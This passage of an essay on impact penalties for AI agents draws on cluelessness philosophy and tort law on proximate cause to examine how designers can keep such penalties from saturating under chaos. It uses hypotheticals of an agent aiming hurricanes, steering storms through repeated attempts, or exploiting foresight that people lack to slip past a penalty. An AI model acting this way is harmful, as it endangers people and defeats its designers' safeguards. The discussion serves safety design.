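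This works only if the two middle rows are equally likely. Greaves's defence relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give two possibilities the same probability if they have no more evidence for one than for the other. Lenman rejected this principle, as many philosophers do, because it can produce contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours.

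Greaves accepts that the general principle fails but thinks some restricted version must be true. People reasonably expect an unfamiliar coin to land heads half the time, and statisticians analysing medical trials often start from similar assumptions. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. This reasoning seems right, although nobody has stated exactly when it is allowed.

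*Consequentialism and cluelessness*, an online post with the same title as Lenman's paper, replies without relying on a principle of indifference. It argues that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. This may be enough for a person deciding whether to save the child, but an agent that compares forecasts still needs a probability for each outcome.

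In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that judging acts by their actual consequences has a worse problem than our cluelessness about them. It assumes there is a fact about exactly what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which Hájek doubts. A penalty that compares the actual world with the one in which the agent did nothing makes the same assumption. Hájek considers three ways to rescue consequentialism. One counts only short-term consequences described in fairly general terms, which resembles coarse-graining. The other two use probabilities, as a comparison of forecasts does.

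### The paralysis argument

Expected value solves Lenman's problem only for people who weigh harms and benefits equally. Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let someone die, and that saving one life does not make up for taking another. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that such people should do almost nothing. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost any act, such as driving to the shops, changes who is born and so leads to many later harms and benefits.
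2. Nobody has more reason to expect these harms after driving than after staying at home.
3. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing an equal harm.
4. Reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them by the same amount.
5. People who drive do the harms that follow from it, while people who sit still merely allow whatever harms occur.
6. These unforeseeable harms and benefits matter far more than the foreseeable benefits of driving.
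7. People should therefore do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen do not accept this conclusion. They think it shows that something is wrong with the usual view of doing and allowing harm.

MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the argument with a pair of enchanted dice. Anyone who rolls them gets a dollar, but a low roll saves a stranger's life and a high roll kills a stranger. Most people who accept the third and fourth premises would refuse to roll. They think driving to the supermarket is very similar to rolling the dice, except that the deaths are further away.

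Suppose the drive leads to 1,000 later deaths and prevents 1,000 others, and that each death a person causes counts twice as much as each life they save. The drive then scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000, and buying milk hardly changes this. If the person stays at home, we can expect just as many people to live and die, but the person only allows the deaths. If allowed deaths count the same as lives saved, staying at home scores 1,000 − 1,000 = 0.

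A saturated penalty can also make doing nothing the best option. But comparing forecasts would not prevent this paralysis, because the forecast number of deaths is already the same for driving and staying at home. The difference is who causes them. A designer could create the same problem by penalizing an agent for the harms it is expected to cause without subtracting the harms it is expected to prevent. In the dictator example, helping the old lady would then incur a penalty for the 0.21 chance of causing a dictatorship, even though it does not make a dictatorship more likely.

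### Which replies help with impact penalties

Lenman would reply that unforeseeable effects do not count. Courts also ask what people could have foreseen, but MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that foreseeability matters this much morally. If an effect counted only when it was certain, people could take reckless risks. If it counted only above some fixed probability, people could ignore any danger just below that threshold. Pressing a button with a chance just below it of killing a million people would then be as acceptable as pressing one with the same chance of killing one person.

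Comparing forecasts avoids a fixed threshold, since even a small change in probability adds to the penalty. But the summed difference treats a given change in probability the same whether one person or a million might die. The designer could give more weight to worse outcomes, but would need human values to decide which outcomes are worse.

Another reply is that people are not responsible for harm that other people choose to do. Against this, MacAskill and Mogensen give the example of an arms dealer who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing that a competitor will make the sale if he refuses. MacAskill and Mogensen think the dealer should still refuse, even though the dictator would do the killing. An impact penalty that ignored effects passing through other people's choices would let an agent arm a dictator or manipulate voters. A penalty that compared forecasts with and without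 the agent's sale would also be almost zero, because the dictator gets the weapons either way. A designer who wants the agent to refuse would need a separate rule against taking part.

Some philosophers say that an act does harm only if a particular kind of chain of events connects it to the harm. A long and obscure chain might then be unlikely to qualify. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. Pressing a button on the box will leave a certain audience member dead, and whoever presses it plainly kills that person. A comparison of forecasts would also count the death, because it is predictable even though the mechanism is unknown. This supports penalizing an effect according to how predictable it is, regardless of how many steps lead to it.

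The reply closest to comparing forecasts is that driving is fair to everyone because it makes nobody's prospects worse. Each person is as likely to gain as to lose from the changed future, and the driver also gets some milk. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of a self-driving ambulance that will run over a pedestrian if this is necessary to save more passengers. They think a town should not use the ambulance, even though it might make everyone there safer.

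An impact penalty can distinguish these cases if the designer chooses suitable variables. The ambulance predictably increases the number of pedestrians killed by ambulances, even if total deaths fall, whereas the drive to the supermarket doesn't predictably increase any particular kind of death. This distinction may not satisfy someone who thinks all killing is wrong, but it's enough to keep the penalty from saturating.

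The non-identity problem suggests a different reply. If an act harms people only when they would otherwise have been better off, it cannot harm people who would not otherwise have existed. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that many philosophers reject this account of harm. They also expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone an act affects owes their existence to it, and until then the act could still harm many people. A penalty that counted only harm to people who would exist either way could therefore still saturate for centuries, and would later stop protecting anyone.

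One could also argue that sitting still does more than allow things to happen. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you stay there until they suffocate, you have killed them. Designers face the same problem with the null action, for example when a robot stops while holding a heavy box. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett went further. On his account, you make an outcome happen by staying still if most other movements you could have made would have prevented it. Exactly which future unfolds depends on sitting still just as it does on driving. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that each separate event might still have happened after most other movements, so on Bennett's account you may not have made it happen by sitting still.

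MacAskill and Mogensen's solution is the least suitable for an AI agent. They suggest that people can escape paralysis by devoting their lives to improving the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits might then outweigh the unforeseeable harms. They accept that this would be extremely demanding. An agent that followed this advice would try to have an enormous influence on the future, which is what an impact penalty is meant to prevent.

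### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls cases like the old lady's simple cluelessness, because for any distant effect one can imagine, the opposite is equally plausible. In complex cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect one act to have better long-term effects and different reasons to expect the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them against each other.

Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. The nets save children's lives, which increases the population at first. But parents may have fewer children when more of them survive, so the long-term effect on population is uncertain. There are also serious arguments about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Foreign charities might also weaken people's demands for better health care from their own governments.

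These considerations do not come in matching pairs. An argument that the world has too many people is not the mirror image of an argument that it has too few, so there is no reason to think that they have exactly equal weight. And small differences in weight matter. Suppose the direct benefit of some nets is 1 unit, and their indirect effects will be either 100 units good or 100 units bad. If p is the probability that they are good, the expected total is

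1 + 100(2p − 1)

The total is 1 at p = 0.50, 3 at p = 0.51, and −1 at p = 0.49. A donor would need to know p very precisely to tell whether the donation does good on average.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. Even if the distinction is sound, a case can change from simple to complex as an agent learns more. For instance, if the agent discovered that helping people at a certain crossing tends to delay ambulances, the two kinds of story would no longer be equally plausible.

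Greaves herself is unsure how serious complex cluelessness is. Choosing a job or deciding whether to give up caffeine also involves conflicting reasons with no obvious way to weigh them, and most people make such choices without much distress.

### Whether uncertainty needs a single number

Greaves explores the idea that people in complex cases should have imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability estimates instead of one. If every p from 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable, the expected value of the nets ranges from −19 to 21. Under one common rule, a person should prefer one option to another only if it does better on every estimate in the set. The donor would then have no preference between buying the nets and not buying them.

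This is different from thinking the two options are equally good. If they were, a small extra benefit would settle the choice. But adding 1 unit to the value of the nets changes the range to −18 to 22, which still includes zero.

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, argues against this approach. Under the common rule, a single estimate can prevent a comparison, even if the person finds that estimate much less plausible than the others. Evidence can also fail to narrow the set. Suppose somebody knows nothing about a coin's bias and includes every possible belief about it. However often the coin lands heads, the set will still contain beliefs that give heads a very low probability.

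Lewis also points to political forecasting. In December 2017, without looking into the details, Lewis gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum in the next year on leaving the EU or the euro, and none did. Even the typical forecaster does better than chance across many such questions, so rough numbers can contain real information. But these questions resolve within months or years, and Lewis accepts that nobody can check forecasts of long-run consequences. Skill at short-term forecasting is only weak evidence that someone can forecast those consequences.

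Lewis would keep single probabilities but note how easily further investigation could change them. An estimate is resilient if more investigation would hardly change it, as in simple cluelessness, and fragile if more investigation could change it a lot. In complex cases, Lewis thinks people should spend more effort investigating long-term effects before they act.

In a post also called *Cluelessness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2026) summarizes a newer argument for imprecise probabilities. It starts from unawareness, the fact that many possible consequences have never occurred to anyone in much detail. DiGiovanni argues that estimates of an act's total effects should therefore be so imprecise that concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to prefer one act to another. Other values, such as honesty and compassion, could still guide people. The argument drew enough attention that an online forum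 held *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) in August. Unawareness is also a problem for impact penalties, because an agent cannot forecast a kind of damage that neither it nor its designers have imagined, unless the damage also affects a variable on their list.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, use imprecise probabilities to defend the common-sense idea of setting aside consequences we are clueless about. In one version, the donor ignores everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. The child who avoids malaria clearly benefits, so the donor has a reason to buy the nets. In another version, the donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom the overall comparison is clear. Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Kollin and colleagues argue that people can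 follow either version over time without anyone exploiting this.

### Complex effects in an impact penalty

An impact penalty avoids one part of Greaves's problem, because computing it doesn't require knowing whether a change is good. Suppose an agent plans to distribute bednets in a region that will probably have 10 million people in fifty years, give or take 100,000. It thinks the nets are equally likely to raise or lower that number by 500,000. The expected population stays the same, but the range of likely populations changes so much that the summed difference between the forecasts with and without the nets is about 0.98. The agent would get a large penalty even if nobody could say whether a larger population was better.

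But the agent still has to know how likely the change is. If the evidence supports any probability from 1% to 60% that the nets will have an effect of this size, the summed difference could range from about 0.01 to 0.59. If the task is worth 0.9 points and the penalty weight is 2, the total could range from 0.88 to −0.28. The agent would distribute the nets if the total were 0.88 and do nothing if it were −0.28.

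Using the highest reasonable estimate would suit a penalty meant to prevent catastrophes. It would not bring back saturation in simple cases, because every reasonable estimate gives the same forecast with or without the act. In complex cases, though, most ambitious projects could incur a very large penalty, since someone can usually argue plausibly that such a project will transform society. Setting the uncertain effects aside, as Kollin and colleagues suggest for donors, would let the agent work but would remove the penalty where a large effect is possible and poorly understood.

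Lewis's distinction suggests a more practical rule for some of these cases. If an agent's estimate of its impact is fragile, and some reasonable estimates favor acting while others favor doing nothing, the agent could investigate further or ask its operators before acting. It would not need to do this for the effect of its waste heat on next year's hurricanes, because no feasible investigation would change that forecast.

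## How courts limit responsibility for distant consequences

In Ray Bradbury's story "A Sound of Thunder", a time traveller steps on a prehistoric butterfly and changes the world. H2O's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, from an online casebook for law students, opens with this story because courts face the same problem. Almost any act has endless consequences, and a judge has to decide which of them a person should be held liable for.

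In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Causation has two steps, factual cause and what is traditionally called proximate cause. Conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, according to section 26 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs quoted in *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010). Lawyers call this "but for" causation. Proximate cause limits which of those harms the defendant is liable for. The name is misleading, since a proximate cause need not be the nearest one in time or space, and the Restatement prefers "scope of liability".

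H2O gives the example of Dante, who carelessly backs into Priscilla's car. Dante clearly has to pay for the car. Priscilla is a trauma surgeon, and the collision makes her late to the hospital, so a less experienced doctor treats her patient, who dies. The patient would have lived but for Dante's carelessness, so only the second step could excuse Dante from paying for the death.

In a chaotic world, the first step, the "but for" test, excludes very little. If the collision also changes next year's weather and traffic, most of next year's road accidents would not have happened without it. An impact penalty that counted every such consequence would therefore reach its maximum for almost any action. Courts don't hold a driver who parks carefully liable for later accidents, however many would not have happened otherwise. An impact penalty applies to careful acts too, so a legal rule borrowed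 to limit it has to exclude more consequences than it does in court.

### Direct consequences

In 1921 the English Court of Appeal decided that a careless person should pay for all the direct results of their carelessness, however surprising (*In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co*). Stevedores were moving cases of benzine between the holds of a ship when their sling knocked a wooden board into a hold. The board struck a spark, which lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship, a loss of almost £200,000. Arbitrators found that nobody could reasonably have expected a spark, although a falling board might have been expected to do some damage.

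The company that had hired the ship was responsible for the stevedores and had to pay for all the damage. Lord Justice Scrutton reasoned that dropping the board was careless because it could easily have hurt someone or damaged the cargo. He held that a person who acts carelessly is liable for the result even if its exact form was not foreseeable, as long as independent causes did not produce it.

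A designer could copy this rule by penalizing an agent for every direct effect, expected or not. But an agent can only choose between actions based on the effects it expects, so the designer would have to apply the penalty afterwards, during training, and the agent would sometimes be penalized for bad luck. The rule would also excuse an agent that used its cooling fans to aim a hurricane, since many independent causes act on the air between the fans and the coast.

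### Danger to people far away

The best-known American case on the subject is *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co.* (1928). A man was running to catch a train, and two railway guards dislodged his package as they helped him aboard. The package, which was wrapped in newspaper, contained fireworks, and they exploded. The shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, which injured Helen Palsgraf. She won in the lower courts but lost in the New York Court of Appeals by four votes to three.

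Chief Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the guards had not been careless towards her, because nothing about the package suggested danger to anyone so far away. In his words, "the risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed." Someone who jostles a neighbour in a crowd does not wrong the people at the edge of the crowd if the neighbour turns out to be carrying a bomb.

Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that a careless person should be liable to whoever is actually hurt. He still needed a limit, because an act's effects can continue indefinitely, just as a stone thrown into a pond changes the pond's history forever. Courts stop tracing those effects at some point, he wrote, for reasons of convenience, public policy and a rough sense of justice: "This is not logic. It is practical politics." He thought courts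 should weigh several factors, including foresight, directness, the number of intervening causes, and distance in time and space. Palsgraf had been standing perhaps 25 or 30 feet away and was injured at once, so he would have let her keep her award.

A designer could apply Cardozo's rule by comparing forecasts separately for each person or group. The guards' push barely changes the forecast for a passenger at the far end of the platform, so the penalty is close to zero even though the push injures her. However, this could miss a small risk to many people. If an agent releases a pollutant that gives each of 10 million people an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, each person's forecast hardly changes, but the expected toll is 100 deaths. The designer would also need to include the total expected harm in the penalty.

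Andrews wanted courts to consider distance because other causes are more likely to intervene over a longer time. He compared causes to streams that join a river, each with its own colour until they mix completely. A comparison of forecasts already allows for this mixing, since it counts a distant effect only if the agent can still predict it. Giving less weight to later effects as well, as Andrews's concern with distance suggests, would not help further with chaos and would penalise slow, predictable harm far too little. If the weight halved every year, an ice age that begins in twenty years would count for about a millionth as much as one that begins now.

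Chaos theory does not settle the dispute between the two judges. Adams, Brumwell and Glazier (1998), in *At the End of Palsgraf, There is Chaos*, applied it to the case in two ways and reached opposite conclusions. When they emphasized sensitivity to small changes, they concluded that the injury was unforeseeable and the railway should have won. When they looked at which parts of the station were normally stable, they concluded that loose roof tiles had created a foreseeable danger and the railway should have lost. The case involved no loose tiles; they had misread "scales", which Andrews describes as a weighing machine. Even with the facts corrected, someone would still have to decide which description of the station the railway should have had in mind.

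### The kind and extent of the damage

The *Polemis* rule lasted forty years in England before the Privy Council rejected it in an appeal from Australia. The crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* had spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil stuck to a dock's slipways, a minor nuisance that anyone could have foreseen, and later caught fire and damaged the dock. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

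Viscount Simonds (1961), in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd*, held that a careless person is liable only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. To show what was wrong with the old rule from *Polemis*, he imagined two people, A and C, who suffer the same unforeseeable damage, while A also suffers trivial foreseeable damage. Under the old rule, A could recover everything and C nothing. Simonds thought such a law was hard to defend. The foreseeable fouling of the slipways therefore could not make the defendants liable for the fire.

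This rule depends on how finely a court divides damage into kinds. The fire was foreseeable if the kind is "damage to the dock", which also includes the sticky slipways, but not if the kind is "damage by fire". The designer of an impact penalty faces the same choice when listing variables. Forecasting only total damage to docks could make the oil look like a minor risk and overlook fire, while forecasting every possible cause of damage separately may split a large risk into many that look negligible.

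Three years later, an American court extended liability to much larger losses than anyone had expected. In *Petitions of the Kinsman Transit Company*, Judge Friendly (1964) describes how a thaw sent broken ice down the Buffalo River on the night of 21 January 1959. A badly moored ship, the *Shiras*, broke loose. Its watchman failed to release the anchors properly, and it drifted into a second ship, the *Tewksbury*, and tore it loose. The crew of a lift bridge downstream was warned at about 10:48 pm. Raising the bridge took just over two minutes, but the operator on duty was probably in a tavern, and the bridge was only starting to rise when the *Tewksbury* hit it at 11:17. The wreckage and the two ships dammed the river, and water and ice flooded property as far as three miles upstream.

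The ship's owner, the company that ran the dock and the city all had to contribute. Friendly accepted that almost nobody would have predicted this sequence. But the current, the ice and the weight of the ship were what made careful mooring necessary, and the damage was of the same general sort that careless mooring risked. He saw no reason to excuse a person who takes a large risk of small damage and a small risk of greater damage just because the greater damage is what happens. Judge Moore agreed about the collisions but would have denied the flood claims, writing that no one who builds a bridge thinks of it as a potential dam.

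Friendly's reasoning is a good argument against ignoring small probabilities. Suppose careless mooring has a 10% chance of causing 1 unit of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000 units. The expected damage is 0.1 + 1, or 1.1 units. A penalty that ignored any chance below 1% would count only 0.1 units. A designer who followed Friendly would keep the small chance and weight it by the size of the loss.

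Friendly also relied on the fragile-victim rule, under which a defendant "takes the plaintiff as he finds him". An attacker is liable for the full injury if a light blow that would only bruise most people cripples someone with an unusual weakness. An agent usually cannot tell in advance who is fragile, but it can include fragile people when it estimates the average harm. If one person in 1,000 would suffer 500 times the usual harm, the expected harm rises from 1 unit to about 1.5.

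The same rule would fail for the atmosphere, which is so fragile that any nudge eventually changes all its storms. If an agent were penalized for everything that followed from that fragility, the penalty would saturate again. Courts avoid this because they apply the rule only after a defendant has wrongfully hurt someone, and because liability still stops somewhere. Friendly gives the example of a patient who dies because the downed bridge delayed a doctor. He thought few judges would make the shipowner pay, though they might disagree about why. Later courts have cited the Second Circuit's *Kinsman Transit Co. v. City of Buffalo* (1968), a second case about the same accident, for the point that a loss can be foreseeable and still too remote for liability.

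### The risks that made the act careless

Section 29 of the Restatement is meant to replace these tests with a single rule, under which people are liable for a harm only if it came from one of the dangers that made their act legally wrongful. Its drafters illustrate this "risk standard" with a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. The child drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable, because the act was careless on account of the danger that she would shoot someone.

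In *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, Justice Hecht (2009) adopted this standard for Iowa. A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured about 38 feet from a road. A few weeks later, a storm blew the top onto the road, and a pastor swerved to avoid it and crashed. The lower courts had dismissed the claim because they thought the accident unforeseeable. Hecht sent it back for trial, since a jury could reasonably find that leaving the pieces there was careless partly because wind might blow them onto the road.

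Applied to an impact penalty, the risk standard would have designers list the dangers that made them want a penalty, and count only changes in those. In the data-centre case, the list would include "an ice age" but not "different weather on a given day". This prevents saturation, but it supports Filan's suspicion that people have to supply the content. Designers would also have to identify the relevant risks beforehand, whereas a jury can do so after an accident, and the agent may find a danger that nobody listed.

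The standard also implies an unusual baseline. Friendly mentions a driver who loads a car carelessly but drives it safely, and runs someone down. The careless loading did not make this accident more likely, so the driver is not liable for it. The court compares the trip with the same trip done carefully, whereas an impact penalty would usually compare it with staying at home. An agent's designers could instead compare its plan with how a competent engineer would do the job. Normal cooling would then count as almost no impact, and so would the intended benefits of the work. The designers would still have to compare forecasts, because even two careful ways of cooling a building lead to different weather. They would also need to know what careful work looks like, which is hard if the agent is inventing something new.

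### Other people's choices and deliberate harm

An event that comes between a careless act and the harm, called an intervening cause, can end the careless person's responsibility, but not if the event was foreseeable. Simonds said it would be wrong for someone who foresaw the intervening events to escape liability because the damage was "indirect". In a rescuer's lawsuit against a taxi company, the Colorado Supreme Court (2024) summarized a lower court's view that even a deliberate crime does not necessarily end responsibility if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the foreseeable risks.

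An impact penalty that followed this rule would count the foreseeable choices of other people, and of any AI that the agent built.

California has applied a similar idea to AI. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot argue in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The usual limits on liability still apply, so defendants can present evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that they did not cause it.

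Courts treat intended harm more strictly than careless harm. Cardozo limited liability to natural or probable results "at least when unintentional". He also noted that someone who tries to injure one person and hits another by mistake may be liable to the person they hit. One justification for this strictness is that people who want a result choose means that could produce it and try again if they fail, so their success is not a coincidence even if it happens in an odd way.

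Suppose an agent tries to steer a storm into a city by exploiting chaos in the weather, and each attempt has only a 2% chance of success. One attempt changes the forecast probability of a hit by only 0.02, but after 100 independent attempts the chance of at least one hit is 87%. A rule against intended harm would penalize the first attempt as heavily as a success. But inspectors enforcing it would have to look for an intention to cause the harm itself. Cardozo pointed out that even if the guard had thrown the package down on purpose, he would not have threatened Palsgraf, as far as anyone could tell. In the same way, the fact that an agent started a fan on purpose does not show that it intended the storm that followed.

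### Foreseeable to whom, and when

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), a computer science paper, defines responsibility for an outcome that has happened, then uses it to define blame, which takes foresight into account. If a voter's side wins 6–5, that voter is fully responsible, because changing that one vote would have reversed the result. If the side wins 11–0, the voter's responsibility is 1/6, because five other votes would have to change before this one could decide the result. Blame is the responsibility the person should expect to have, averaged over everything they are unsure of.

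In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead begin with the increase in probability

δ = max(0, P(φ|a) − P(φ|a′))

where φ is the bad outcome, a is what the person did and a′ is something else they could have done. They then reduce the blame if a′ would have been costly.

The definitions give different results in Christiano's model of a hurricane that happens only if an odd number of small events occur. Suppose the chance of a hurricane is 0.5 whether or not someone sneezes. Whenever there is a hurricane, the sneeze made the difference, so the expected responsibility under the earlier definition is 0.5, and by the same reasoning everyone would be responsible for the weather. The later definition in effect compares forecasts with and without the sneeze, so δ is 0.5 − 0.5, or 0. However, it counts only increases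 in the chance of a bad outcome, so someone has to specify which outcomes are bad.

Both definitions also depend on whose probabilities are used. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor is not to blame for the patient's death if judged by what the doctor believed, but a lawyer would reply that the doctor should have known. Hecht reports that the Restatement's drafters preferred their risk standard partly because a foreseeability test leaves unclear "what must be foreseen, by whom, and at what time".

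Simonds judged people by what a reasonable person would foresee. Krakovna similarly says that people get around the butterfly effect by counting themselves responsible only for easily predictable effects. Someone who walks into a busy street is responsible for being hit by a car, but someone who walks past a building is not responsible for being hit by a falling brick. If an AI predicts better than people do, this standard lets it cause effects that it foresees but a reasonable person would not. The same loophole arises when a penalty uses a weaker model than the planner's. Judging the AI by what it foresees itself closes the loophole, but excuses an AI whose model leaves out something obvious.

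Older law suggests a way to combine a reasonable person's forecast with the agent's own. In *Sharp v. Powell*, an 1872 case that Simonds discusses, a man washed a van in the street. The water ran towards a drain blocked with ice and froze, and a horse slipped and broke its leg. The van's owner was not liable, but Chief Justice Bovill said that a wrongdoer could be liable for such an unusual result if he knew, or had reasonable means of knowing, what was likely to cause it. Similarly, a designer could calculate the penalty under each forecast and use the larger penalty. These invented figures show the effect.

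| Case | Reasonable person's forecast | Agent's forecast | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat reshuffles the weather | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent aims a hurricane in a way only it can predict | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The agent overlooks a gas leak that any engineer would expect | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The combined rule does not saturate in the first case, because neither forecast changes. It would make an agent too cautious wherever people wrongly expect harm, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for catching the other two cases.

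Whether a consequence seems foreseeable also depends on when people judge it. Friendly criticized an earlier decision about a speeding taxi that collided with another car and hit a building. Twenty minutes later, as people were removing the taxi, part of the building fell on a spectator. The court called this a foreseeable result of driving too fast. Friendly warned that step-by-step analysis after the event can make almost anything seem foreseeable. People who rate an agent's actions during training could make the same mistake if they already know what happened. Designers can reduce this risk by showing raters only what the agent could have known when it acted, and asking for their forecasts before revealing the outcome.
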